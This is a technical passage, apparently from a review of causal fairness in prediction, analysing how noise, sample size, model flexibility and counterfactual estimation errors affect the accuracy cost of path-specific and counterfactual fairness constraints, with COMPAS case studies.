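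The pattern is the same for a numerical outcome if the model predicts a full probability distribution and is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability density at the true value. In the salary example, counterfactual fairness raises the squared loss by 4 at every noise level. It raises the logarithmic loss by at least an amount close to 1 bit when σ² is near zero, but by at least 0.13 bits at σ² = 20. So for the same data and constraint, whether noise reduces the accuracy cost can depend on the score alone.

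### Estimation error in finite samples

So far we have assumed that the coefficients are known, but a developer has to estimate them, and noise makes the estimates worse. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, studies a linear model with d coefficients fitted by ordinary least squares to n records, with noise variance σ². The fitted model's expected loss exceeds that of the best linear predictor by about σ²d/n when d is much smaller than n. The excess is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1) when the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero and the true relationship is linear.

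Mourtada also proves that, if the outcome is linear and the true coefficients could be anything, no other method has a smaller worst-case error. Leaving out the protected attribute amounts to assuming that its coefficient is zero. When the true coefficient is near zero, this assumption is almost right, and the constrained model can predict better on average than the unconstrained one because it has one fewer coefficient to estimate.

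The four-variable example shows how much noise this takes. The full model estimates three coefficients, so its expected excess loss is 3σ²/(n − 4). The re-fitted model estimates two, but for this model the unexplained part of X counts as extra noise. Its expected excess loss is

0.6 + 2(σ² + 0.6)/(n − 3)

With n = 1,000, the two are equal at σ² ≈ 598, where the inputs explain 0.5% of the variance in the outcome. With n = 100, they are equal at σ² ≈ 58, where the inputs explain 5%.

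In general, leaving out the attribute lowers the expected loss when its direct effect α is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. This happens when α²V is less than about σ²/n, where V is the variance of the attribute that the other inputs leave unexplained. In the salary example with σ² = 20, re-fitting without sex adds 0.5 to the population loss, so it lowers the expected loss only with fewer than about 40 records. If men earned $200 more than equally experienced women instead of $2,000, the threshold would be about 4,000 records.

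This effect is also known outside fairness research. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) discusses a result by Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), who showed that a regression that wrongly omits some inputs predicts better than the true model when the data are very noisy, the omitted coefficients are small, the inputs are highly correlated, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs vary little. A fairness constraint that improves test accuracy on a small, noisy dataset may do so for these reasons alone.

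Noise does not lower the accuracy cost of the effect-preserving predictor, which takes the weights on Z and W from the full model but drops the X term. In the full model, errors in the weights partly offset one another because the inputs are correlated. For example, when the weight on W is too high, the weight on X tends to be too low. Dropping X removes this offset and raises the estimation error from 3σ²/(n − 4) to 4.33σ²/(n − 4).

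At σ² = 25 and n = 1,000, the expected cost relative to the fitted full model is 2.03 for the effect-preserving predictor, slightly more than its population value of 2.0, and 0.58 for the re-fitted predictor, slightly less than its population value of 0.6. Errors in estimated counterfactuals also add to the loss, and Zhou and colleagues bound them separately.

### A simulation across six noise levels

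In the simulation described in the previous section, Edström and colleagues set the noise level σ² to 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in both the four-variable example and its product version. They used 500 datasets per noise level, each with 1,000 training records, and set the penalty weight λ to 0.5, 1, 10 or 100 times σ².

The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 nodes per layer for the sum and 64 for the product. Edström and colleagues tuned some copies of the unconstrained network with only a penalty on the direct influence of X, and others with both penalties at the same weight. They also tested the unconstrained network with X set to its mean.

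Networks with the single penalty predicted better than those with both penalties in the four-variable example, but worse in the product version. Setting X to its mean worked reasonably well in the four-variable example, where the effects of Z and W stayed close to the true ones. In the product version, it gave poor predictions and distorted those effects more than the tuned networks did.

Every predictor's loss rose with σ². The plots subtract σ² from the loss, so noise in the test outcomes doesn't explain the rise. For the unconstrained network, the remaining loss is estimation error, because its population excess loss is zero at every noise level. At σ² = 25, the linear formula gives an error of only 0.08 for three coefficients, but the networks have 1,217 parameters for the sum and 4,481 for the product, with 1,000 training records. The formula does not apply when there are more parameters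 than records, but a network that behaved like a linear model with 50 coefficients would have an error of about 1.3, twice the population cost of re-fitting.

Despite this, the unconstrained network had the lowest loss in every scenario, so the experiment never reached a break-even point. This agrees with the linear calculation, in which σ² = 25 is far below the threshold of about 600 for 1,000 records.

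### How much of the rise comes from the penalty

For the tuned networks, σ² and λ rose together. Edström and colleagues scaled λ with σ² to keep the penalties in proportion to the prediction loss, whose lowest possible value is σ². But fair tuning measures that loss against the unconstrained network's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, so its prediction term does not include σ². Raising λ from 1 to 25 therefore makes the penalty 25 times as strong relative to the prediction term.

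At σ² = 0, the scaling makes λ zero, which removes the penalty. The tuned network is then a copy of the unconstrained one and already minimises its objective. Three of the predictors in the plots are therefore the same unconstrained network at this noise level. The exception is the predictor with X set to its mean, which does not use λ.

The loss curves from the previous section show how the growing penalty would affect the loss without estimation error. For the four-variable example, the excess loss is 0.6 × min(1, λ/1.2)² with a penalty on X only and 2 × min(1, λ/4)² with both penalties. The simulation's λ values give the following excess losses.

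| σ² | λ = 0.5σ², X only | λ = 0.5σ², both | λ = σ², X only | λ = σ², both | λ = 10σ² or 100σ², X only | λ = 10σ² or 100σ², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 9, 16 and 25 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 2.00 |

With both penalties and λ = σ², the excess loss rises from 0 to 2.00 as σ² increases from 0 to 4. This rise comes entirely from the increase in λ, but a plot of these numbers would look like evidence that fairness constraints increase the loss more in noisier data. Above σ² = 9 the curves are flat, so any further rise in the simulated losses must come from estimation error or training difficulties.

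The table also shows that, in the four-variable example, networks with the single penalty have the higher calculated loss at low noise (σ² = 1 and λ = σ²), although they generally predict better in the simulation.

Training difficulties are plausible at the other end of the range. With λ = 100σ² and σ² = 25, the penalty weight is 2,500, about 2,000 times the value that removes the direct effect in the calculation. An average leftover influence of 0.001 would add 2.5 to the objective, almost as much as the 3 a network would lose by predicting the same value for everybody. Small fluctuations in training could easily reduce a network's accuracy under such a penalty.

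The product version has a milder form of the same problem. Its penalty on X alone adds at most 0.42λ² to anyone's squared loss. With λ = σ², the average excess loss is therefore at most 0.42 at σ² = 1, but it is close to its ceiling of 4.8 at σ² = 25. The excess loss rises more than tenfold, and the noise contributes nothing to the rise.

The noise levels are also not comparable between the two settings. The predictable variance is 3 in the four-variable example and 54 in the product version, so at σ² = 25, the highest noise level in the product data, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.12 in the first and 2.2 in the second. To match the other setting's ratio at σ² = 25, the four-variable example would need σ² = 1.4, and the product version would need σ² = 450. A difference in how strongly the loss responds to noise might therefore come from the range of noise levels rather than the interaction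 between X, Z and W.

Scaling λ by σ² also leaves the penalty's strength dependent on the units. Switching from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies σ² by 1,000,000, but λ has to grow by a factor of only 1,000 to keep the absolute penalty equally strong. The same multiple of σ² would therefore make the penalty 1,000 times as strong.

### Separating noise from penalty strength

The simulation allows a rough comparison across noise levels at a nearly constant λ. The penalty weight is 10 at σ² = 1 (multiple 10), 9 at σ² = 9 (multiple 1), 8 at σ² = 16 (multiple 0.5), and 12.5 at σ² = 25 (multiple 0.5). In the four-variable example, all four weights are large enough to remove the direct effect completely, with one penalty or both, so the population excess loss is the same in each case and any trend across them comes from estimation or training. The predictor with X set to its mean allows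 a similar comparison, because its population excess loss is 2.0 for the sum and 54 for the product at every noise level.

A new experiment could separate the effects of noise and penalty strength by testing the same values of λ, for example 0, 1, 4, 10 and 100, at every noise level, including σ² = 0. For squared error, the population theory predicts that the excess loss changes with λ but not with σ². If the excess loss still rose with σ² at a fixed λ, repeating the experiment with 100,000 training records instead of 1,000 would show whether estimation error or the constraint was responsible. Estimation error in a linear model would shrink by a factor of about 100, but excess loss caused by the constraint would stay the same.

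The results would also be easier to read if the product version used 18 times the noise variance of the four-variable example, so that the signal-to-noise ratios match. The reported cost should be the difference in error between the constrained and unconstrained networks on the same test records. In a test set of 1,000 records at σ² = 25, the average squared noise has a standard deviation of 1.1, which is larger than the whole cost of re-fitting. Taking the difference cancels this variation, and averaging over 500 datasets reduces what is left.

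### Finite-sample theory of fairness-accuracy frontiers

Theorists have recently begun to calculate how noise and sample size affect the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, though not for causal constraints. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a single linear model that must serve two groups whose outcomes depend differently on the inputs. They define unfairness as the difference between the groups' mean squared errors. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's error. In the case they focus on, changing this weight traces the frontier, the set of models for which improving either fairness or accuracy worsens the other.

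They derive the extra weighted loss from having n records instead of the whole population. One part is proportional to σ²d/n, as in ordinary regression. This is the only part if the developer already knows how the inputs vary within each group, for example from application files without recorded outcomes. Otherwise there is a second part, which grows with the squared difference between the groups' coefficients. It arises because the best compromise between the two groups depends on how much their inputs vary, which the developer must then estimate. It does not depend on σ², so it would remain even if the outcomes contained no noise.

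To reduce the first part, the developer should collect more records from whichever group has noisier outcomes, more variable inputs or a greater weight. To reduce the second part, the developer should collect about the same number from each group. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, the best share of records for one group moved towards one half as the difference between the groups' coefficients grew.

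Estimation error affects the two groups unequally. With a finite sample of size n, the weighted loss can only rise above its population minimum, and the expected rise shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Each group's error can rise or fall, and the change shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. Fallah and colleagues prove that, with large enough samples and inputs that vary equally in all directions, a given group ends up with a lower error than intended in about half of all datasets. The other group's error then rises by enough to make the weighted total worse. A developer who checks only the total may therefore miss a much larger shift between the groups.

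Related work on demographic parity separates the cost of the constraint from the cost of estimation. The target in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) is the regressor closest to the unconstrained optimum among those that satisfy demographic parity exactly. The paper studies how small the worst-case expected error can be for any method whose unfairness disappears as the sample grows. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) set a tolerance for the distance between any two groups' prediction distributions and derive rates at which their estimator improves with more data. In tests on simulated data and 2018 California census data, they distinguish between whether the predictor meets the tolerance on the calibration data and how fair and accurate it is on new data.

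These results do not transfer directly to constraints on causal paths, which concern the attribute's effect on predictions rather than differences in error. But the contrast between 1/n and 1/√n also appears in the four-variable example. With 1,000 records, the effect-preserving predictor's weight on W has a standard error of 0.03 at σ² = 1 and 0.16 at σ² = 25. At the higher noise level, the permitted effect of W should be 1 but would fall between about 0.7 and 1.3 in 95% of samples. The same errors add only 0.11 to the average squared loss, compared with 25 from noise.

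## Model flexibility and errors in the causal model

In the salary example, a linear predictor can remove the direct effect of sex only by giving sex a coefficient of zero. But the constraint requires only that changing sex while holding experience fixed does not change the prediction on average across people. Because this is a single equation, a predictor that can take any shape can satisfy it in many ways, some of which add less loss than dropping sex.

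### The smallest adjustment that satisfies the constraint

Nabi and Benkeser derived the best predictor under such a constraint without assuming any particular model. Write m(x, w) for the unconstrained predictor and θ for its effect along the blocked paths. For any predictor f, the same effect equals the population average of f(X, W) · G(X, W), where the weight G depends on the data-generating process but not on f. Nabi and Benkeser call G the gradient of the constraint, because it gives the rate at which the effect changes when the prediction for a given kind of person changes. For squared error, the best constrained predictor and its excess loss are

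f*(x, w) = m(x, w) − θ · G(x, w) / E[G²]

excess loss = θ² / E[G²]

G averages to zero, so E[G²] is its variance. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The constraint requires the adjustment h = f − m to satisfy E[hG] = −θ, so E[h²] ≥ θ²/E[G²], with equality only if h is proportional to G. For cross-entropy, the adjustment is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the constrained prediction, so predictions near 0% or 100% move less.

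In the two-path example with all parameters equal to 1, the unconstrained predictor is X + W and θ is 1. The direct effect compares the predictions for men and women over the women's distribution of experience. Calculating it from the men in the data requires weighting each man by the density of his experience among women divided by its density among men, which is e^(0.5−w). Half the population are men, so G is 2e^(0.5−w) for men and −2 for women. Its variance is 2 + 2e ≈ 7.44, and the smallest excess loss is 1/7.44 ≈ 0.134.

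The best linear predictor without a coefficient on sex is 1.2W + 0.4, which has an excess loss of 0.20. Allowing any curved function of experience lowers this only to 0.199, so almost all of the reduction in loss comes from using sex. The flexible predictor is W + 0.27 for women and W + 1 − 0.27e^(0.5−W) for men, and the difference between them is positive at some levels of experience and negative at others.

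Blocking the indirect effect as well adds a second equation. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, define the indirect effect with the attribute held at 1, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Both are zero only if the average prediction is the same for women, for men, and for men if they had the women's experience. Making the first two averages equal adds 1 to the loss, and making the third equal to them adds 1/(2(e − 1)) ≈ 0.29. The total is 1.29, compared with 2.0 for the linear predictor, which is a constant under both constraints.

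### What the adjustment does to individuals

The table shows the predictions in thousands of dollars above the baseline. On average, men have 1 year of experience above the baseline, and women have 0.

| Experience | Woman, no constraint | Man, no constraint | Woman, direct blocked | Man, direct blocked | Woman, both blocked | Man, both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | −1.73 | −4.28 | −1 | 4.51 |
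| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.73 | −1.21 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.27 | 3.98 | 4 | 2.47 |

With the direct effect blocked, most men still get a higher prediction than women with the same experience. Men with little experience get a lower one, and these differences average to zero over the women's distribution of experience. Changing the predictions for men with little experience adds little to the average loss because there are few such men, but it has a large effect on the constraint because many women have that little experience. Half of the men's added loss falls on the 2.3% of men with the least experience.

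With both effects blocked, the prediction falls as experience rises for about 15% of men, and a man two years below the baseline gets a higher prediction than a man three years above it. Women keep the full return on experience, because this definition of the indirect effect involves only the formula for men. If the definition holds the attribute at 0 instead, the smallest excess loss is 0.43. Both effects are then formally zero, but the average predictions for men and women still differ by $1,460, compared with $2,000 originally. In the linear model, the two definitions are equivalent.

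The flexible predictor's lower excess loss when the direct effect is blocked also depends on increasing the permitted indirect effect from 1 to 1.46. If the indirect effect has to stay at 1, as Plečko and Bareinboim require, the best flexible predictor is W + 0.5, with an excess loss of 0.25, the same as in the linear case.

Nabi and Benkeser found the same concentration in an example with a background variable that is spread evenly from −2 to 2. Membership of the advantaged group becomes more common as the variable rises, and membership raises the expected outcome by 0.75. Predicting for everybody as if they were in the disadvantaged group increases the loss by 0.28. Adding the best constant to those predictions reduces the increase to 0.14, and the best adjustment reduces it to 0.10. At the top of the range, the best adjustment raises predictions by 1.12 for the 12% of people in the disadvantaged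 group, which is more than the whole effect of membership, and lowers them by 0.15 for the other 88%.

Positivity is the assumption that both groups occur at every value of the other variables. Where it nearly fails, a few large changes satisfy the constraint, which Nabi and Benkeser call a "blessing of positivity violations". They warn that some people then bear most of the correction, and suggest that constraints holding separately at each value of the covariates may be more suitable. Counterfactual fairness goes further and applies to each person. In the cubic test model of Zhou and colleagues, it adds 10.75 to the loss, compared with 4 for removing only the average effect.

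### Fitting the constrained model

To use the formula, a developer has to estimate the unconstrained predictor, the probability of belonging to each group, and the distribution of the mediators in each group. Nabi and Benkeser simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes, from 100 to 1,600 records, and measured loss and remaining unfairness on a million further observations. With correctly specified models, loss and unfairness both approached their theoretical values as the sample grew.

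When the outcome model omitted an interaction between two background variables, no version of the method reached the best possible loss, but two of the four ways of estimating θ still brought the unfair effect to zero in large samples. These two estimate the effect in the fitted predictor, which is the effect the adjustment has to cancel even when the predictor is wrong. An estimator of the effect on the real outcome cancels the wrong amount. A developer can therefore meet the constraint with an inaccurate outcome model, provided the model of the mediators and the groups is right.

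Earlier work by Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser shows how much the fitting method alone can affect accuracy. They simulated 5,000 records, a fifth of them without outcomes, and constrained a direct effect of 2.19 to between −0.05 and 0.05. The mean squared error was 1.00 without a constraint, 3.50 with the older averaging method of Nabi and Shpitser, and 1.17 with a method that also adjusts the distribution of the background variables.

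Nabi and colleagues explain the improvement with a theorem. When the fitting procedure can change more parts of the joint distribution, the closest distribution that satisfies the constraint is at least as close to the real one. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not the same as predictive accuracy. Two of their methods had almost equal divergences, 7.220 and 7.225, but errors of 3.38 and 1.57. The method with an error of 1.17 meets the constraint partly by reweighting the background variables, so its reported direct effect refers to the reweighted population and may be larger among the real applicants.

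### Why equivalent methods differ in samples

The synthetic tests of Zhou and colleagues satisfy both assumptions of their lower bound. One regression test is the cubic model, with a noise variance of 1, and the other is a linear model with W in place of W³. Two classification tests use the same two formulas to set the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Zhou and colleagues compared an unconstrained model with four fair ones:

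- a model trained on U alone, as Kusner and colleagues proposed
- a model trained on U and on the average of a person's actual and counterfactual W, from Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023)
- an adjusted version of an equal-opportunity predictor, from Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2023)
- their own method, which averages an unconstrained model's outputs for the person and the counterfactual

In the regression tests, all four methods have the same population optimum. The average of the two values of W is U + 0.5, which provides no information beyond U, and the third method differs from the fourth only if the attribute interacts with W in the conditional mean.

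In the samples, however, averaging the outputs gave the lowest error, although the models based on U, on U with averaged W, and on averaged outputs were all perfectly fair when given the true counterfactuals. This held for both nearest-neighbour models, which average the outcomes of the most similar training records, and small neural networks.

Estimation error can explain the difference. Suppose the groups are equally large and the model averages five neighbours, the default in the software library that Zhou and colleagues used. For a model trained on U alone, the five neighbours include both men and women, so their outcomes differ because of the attribute as well as the noise. The model in effect treats the attribute's influence as extra noise, and flexible models are sensitive to noise. Its estimation error is about (1 + 0.25)/5 = 0.25 for the linear outcome and (1 + 10.75)/5 = 2.35 for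 the cubic one. An unconstrained model that sees the attribute finds neighbours in the same group, so each of its predictions has an error of about 1/5. The averaging method removes the attribute's influence after the model has learned it, by averaging two independent predictions, which halves the error to 0.1 for both outcomes. These figures leave out the error from differences between the neighbours' inputs and the person's own.

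### Errors in the estimated counterfactuals

Real applications do not come with true counterfactuals. Zhou and colleagues bound the damage when the estimated counterfactual value of W is wrong by at most ε. They assume that the optimal unconstrained prediction changes by at most L for each unit of W. The predictions for a person and the true counterfactual then differ by at most Lε on average, and the squared loss exceeds the smallest possible loss under exact fairness by at most

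Var(X) · L²ε² + 2 · Var(X) · Lε · E|D|

where D is again the attribute's effect on the expected outcome of someone with a given U. For cross-entropy, the corresponding bound is Lε, with L measured on the log-odds.

In the salary example, L is 1, Var(X) is 1/4 and D is 4. An error of up to half a year of experience therefore causes a gap of at most $500 and adds at most 0.06 + 1 = 1.06 to the loss of 4. Both are this large if a developer estimates the influence of sex on experience as 2.5 years instead of 2. If b is the assumed difference in years, the averaging method predicts W + 1 + b/2 for women and W + 1 − b/2 for men.

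| Assumed difference in experience (b) | Excess loss | Gap between a person and the true counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 5.06 | $500 |
| 2 years (correct) | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 years | 3.06 | $500 |
| 0 | 1 | $2,000 |

Underestimating the influence of sex on experience makes the predictions more accurate and less fair. In the last row, the developer assumes that sex has no influence on experience, and the method returns W + 1, the predictor that blocks only the direct effect. Every row passes as perfectly fair in an audit that uses the developer's counterfactuals. A small measured loss of accuracy can therefore be a sign that the causal model understates the influence of the attribute.

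The same bound on unfairness holds when the developer also has to estimate the predictor, because the proof doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. But L must then describe the fitted model. A nearest-neighbour model has no finite L, because its predictions jump when the set of neighbours changes.

Zhou and colleagues tested such errors by adding random noise to U and to the counterfactual values of W. As the noise grew, all the fair methods became less accurate and especially less fair, but averaging the outputs remained the best method at every noise level. One reason is that only half of each averaged prediction depends on an estimate. In the linear test, if the errors for a person and the counterfactual are small and independent, with standard deviation s, the expected gap is about 1.1s for the averaging method and 2.3s for a model trained on U.

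The ranking changed when the error was constant, with every estimate too high by 0.001. The two methods that use U were then fairer than the averaging method, but less accurate. They use the same wrong value for the person and the counterfactual, so their predictions for the two still agree. The nearest-neighbour version of the averaging method uses the shifted value in only one of its two terms, and a tiny shift can change which neighbours it uses. Using the exact formula for the unconstrained predictor largely solved the problem.

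The exact formula was also less affected by random noise, which suggests that much of the damage comes from applying a trained model to inputs unlike its training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore also train on the estimated counterfactuals, as in their law-school test, labeling each with the real person's outcome. If the counterfactuals are correct, a model trained on the real and counterfactual data learns the best fair predictor directly, because each group's data then includes, for any given U, outcomes from both groups. This version did better than the plain one on the simulated law-school data. It also performed well on simulated data based on the Adult income records, where the model that estimated the counterfactuals had a different structure from the one that generated the data.

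When counterfactuals use fresh noise, the groups' prediction distributions must match at every level of ability. No two students have exactly the same ability, so Generali Lince and colleagues divide ability into bands and match the groups within each one. Wide bands mix students who should be treated separately, while narrow bands contain too few records to estimate a distribution. For two groups and distributions that change moderately with ability, their rule gives 15 bands for 10,000 records and 64 for a million. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no almost-fair method can improve on their method's n^(−1/3) rate in the worst case.

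When a system makes repeated decisions about the same people, estimation errors can accumulate. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds both the unfairness and the lost performance of such a system in terms of the errors in its estimated counterfactual states and rewards. The part of the performance bound that comes from errors during deployment tends to grow with the number of time steps.

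### Constraints that hold only on the training data

A very flexible model can satisfy a constraint on the training records without becoming fair. In the extreme case, it changes its predictions only for those records, so the measured effect falls to zero but new applicants get the same predictions as before.

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that large networks trained under group fairness constraints looked fair on training data but not on test data, where the constraints sometimes increased unfairness. Tuning the constraint on held-out data did not help. Even when a constraint worked on new data, it could increase unfairness between other groups. On a set of chest X-rays, a penalty that brought results for men and women closer together made results more unequal across age groups.

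*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) examined MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that aims to equalise error rates between groups. A network that fits every training record makes no training errors in any group, so the penalty is zero and no longer affects training. The paper calls this an "illusion of fairness". Under the fairness constraint, smaller networks sometimes had lower error than larger ones, although the larger ones did better without it. A demographic parity penalty does not vanish in this way, because it depends only on the predictions, not on whether they are correct. The same should be true of penalties on causal effects, which also depend only on the predictions.

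Later results are mixed. *Equal Improvability* (2022) found no such overfitting in an over-parameterised network trained on German credit records. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes a remedy that limits flexibility by training the network without a constraint and then adjusting only its last layer for fairness.

*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between training and test unfairness on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to predict reoffending, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Every method tested had a gap, including unconstrained training, and the gap was largest with few records. Some fairness penalties narrowed it slightly, while others made it up to twice as large as in the unconstrained model.

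They also prove upper bounds on the gap for demographic parity. The bounds grow with the amount of information the trained model contains about its training records, and with 1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2), where n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. With 1,000 records, this term is 2.7 times as large for groups of 100 and 900 as for two equal groups. A small group keeps the population loss low, as in the earlier formulas, but makes the fairness of the fitted model harder to guarantee.

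None of these experiments used a causal constraint. But a penalty on an average causal effect is also an average over training records, so a network could overfit it in the same way. The best flexible predictor in the salary example seems especially prone to this overfitting because it relies on the few men with very little experience. With 1,000 records, only about a dozen men are more than a year below the baseline.

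### Learning the causal effect while making decisions

A lender or employer may learn from its own decisions instead of a fixed dataset, and the constraint then causes a further loss. *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (Huh, Bae and Lee, 2026) studies this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. An action is fair if its expected reward would change by at most a set tolerance had the protected attribute been different. The learner never observes the counterfactual reward, so it has to infer it from a model that the actual and counterfactual cases share. The total loss is the reward lost relative to the best fair actions plus the amount by which the chosen actions exceed the tolerance.

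Sometimes no amount of data can show whether an action is fair. In one constructed example, action 1 has an expected reward of 3/4 and action 2 has 1/2. In one world, action 1 would also have an expected reward of 3/4 for the counterfactual person, so it is fair. In another world it would have 1/8, so it is unfair. The observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so no learner can tell them apart. Avoiding action 1 loses reward in the first world, and choosing it violates the constraint in the second. Over T rounds, every strategy has an expected total loss of at least T/8 in at least one of the two worlds.

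If the observed data cover every direction in which the model's parameters can vary, learning is possible but slow. Huh and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the total loss of any strategy over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), and they give an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. The loss per round therefore falls as T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many rounds. In ordinary logistic bandits, which have no fairness constraint, algorithms achieve a total loss of order √T, so halving the loss per round takes only four times as many rounds.

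The slower rate arises because the actions that reveal whether another action is fair can have low rewards. To detect a difference of size a, the learner needs a number of these low-reward trials proportional to 1/a². If it does not detect the difference, it can lose up to a in every round. Over T rounds, the two losses balance when a is proportional to T^(−1/3), which gives a total loss of order T^(2/3).

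In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, Huh and colleagues changed only how much the observed data revealed about one parameter that mattered for counterfactuals, keeping the rewards and the set of fair actions the same. As the data revealed less, their measure of learning difficulty rose from 2.6 to 21.5. In theory, the loss grows with the cube root of this measure, so the loss should roughly double. The algorithm that fixes its exploration period in advance did commit larger violations and lose more reward, though a fully informed decision-maker would have done equally well in every case.

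## Losses measured on real data

Most of the losses described so far come from formulas or simulations, where the researcher knows the causal equations. Nobody knows these equations for real records, so researchers assume a causal diagram, train predictors with and without a constraint, and compare how well each predicts the recorded outcomes. Several have used COMPAS, a set of records that the news organisation ProPublica obtained from Broward County, Florida. It covers more than 11,000 defendants whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 with a commercial risk score of the same name.

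### Reoffending with race, sex and age protected

Edström and colleagues predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Their sample was 60% African-American and 40% Caucasian, and 47% of the defendants reoffended. The inputs were race, sex, age, the number of prior offences and the degree of the charge. In their causal diagram, race, sex and age influence reoffending both directly and through prior offences and the charge. The constraint blocked the three direct paths and allowed the indirect ones.

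The unconstrained predictor was a network with two hidden layers of 64 nodes. To limit overfitting, Edström and colleagues trained it to reproduce the predictions of five other networks for records those networks had not been trained on. They then fair-tuned copies of it with a weight of 10 on the blocked paths and a weight of 0, 1 or 10 on the permitted paths. For another predictor, they set everyone's age to the mean and everyone's race and sex to the most common values. They repeated the procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original.

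AUC in the table, called AUROC in the fraud results, measures how well the model ranks reoffenders above non-reoffenders. The F1 score combines the share of predicted reoffenders who did reoffend with the share of actual reoffenders the model identified. The last two columns measure violations of the two derivative criteria, and lower values are better.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Influence left on blocked paths | Distortion of permitted paths |
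|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Tuned, permitted-path weight 10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Tuned, permitted-path weight 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Tuned, permitted-path weight 0 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes fixed | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

The constraints lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. Predicting that nobody reoffends would be right 53% of the time, so the constraints removed between a fifth and two fifths of the unconstrained network's improvement over that baseline. The 95% interval for the unconstrained network's AUC was 0.73 to 0.76, above the constrained models' intervals, which all lay between 0.67 and 0.71.

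Increasing the weight on the permitted paths from 1 to 10 raised accuracy only from 0.65 to 0.66 and left AUC at 0.69. It cut the distortion of the permitted effects by more than three quarters, but some influence returned along the blocked paths. AUC probably stayed the same because there are few inputs. Once the direct effects of race, sex and age are removed, only prior offences and the degree of the charge distinguish defendants, and most reasonable ways of weighting them rank people similarly.

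The most accurate constrained model also kept more of the influence of race and sex than the table suggests. Its penalty acts on derivatives, which describe tiny changes, but race and sex have only two values in these data. Switching a defendant's recorded race changed the unconstrained network's log-odds by 0.29 on average and this model's by 0.08. For sex, the changes were 0.38 and 0.11. More than a quarter of each effect remained, which may explain part of the model's small lead in accuracy. The two tuned models with lower weights on the permitted paths removed both effects almost completely.

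Fixing the protected attributes gave nearly the same AUC as tuning but a much lower F1 score. A shift in everyone's predicted risk would have this effect, because it changes who falls above the 0.5 threshold without changing the ranking.

### The same records with only race protected

Plečko and Bareinboim treated race, coded as White or Non-White, as the only protected attribute. Sex and age were background factors, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge were mediators. They measured path-specific excess loss as the fall in AUC when an effect is blocked, averaged over the orders in which the effects can be blocked. Blocking the indirect effect lowered AUC by about 12 points, blocking the spurious effect lowered it by about 6, and blocking the direct effect barely lowered it.

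The three averages add up to about 18 points, the loss from blocking everything. If the unconstrained AUC was near the 0.75 that Edström and colleagues measured, the fully constrained predictor would score about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. Blocking the indirect effect shrank the gap between the groups' average predictions by about 5 points, and blocking the spurious effect shrank it by about 3.

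One study thus finds a clear loss from blocking direct effects and the other finds hardly any. They classify the same variables differently:

| | Edström and colleagues | Plečko and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Protected, direct path blocked | Protected, each kind of effect blocked in turn |
| Sex and age | Protected, direct paths blocked | Background factors, part of the spurious effect |
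| Prior offences and charge | Permitted | Mediators, part of the indirect effect |
| AUC lost | 6 to 7 points | Direct about 0, spurious 6, indirect 12 |

Age is the most likely explanation. Edström and colleagues count its influence as a direct effect, and Plečko and Bareinboim count whatever part of it they remove as spurious. This is an inference, since neither study blocks the direct effect of age alone, but a rough calculation supports it. With 60% of defendants in one racial group, a shift of 0.29 in the log-odds adds about 0.29² × 0.24 = 0.02 to the variance of the log-odds. With men making up 80% of defendants, the shift of 0.38 between the sexes also adds about 0.02. If the log-odds are normally distributed with the same spread among reoffenders and non-reoffenders, an AUC of 0.75 corresponds to a variance of about 1.1 and an AUC of 0.69 to about 0.55. Race and sex contribute far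 too little variance to account for that fall.

The two constraints are not equivalent. Removing the spurious effect of race requires only that differences in age and sex between the racial groups stop affecting the groups' average predictions. A predictor could meet this condition and still use age to some extent, so the similarity between the losses (6 points and 6 to 7 points) may be partly a coincidence.

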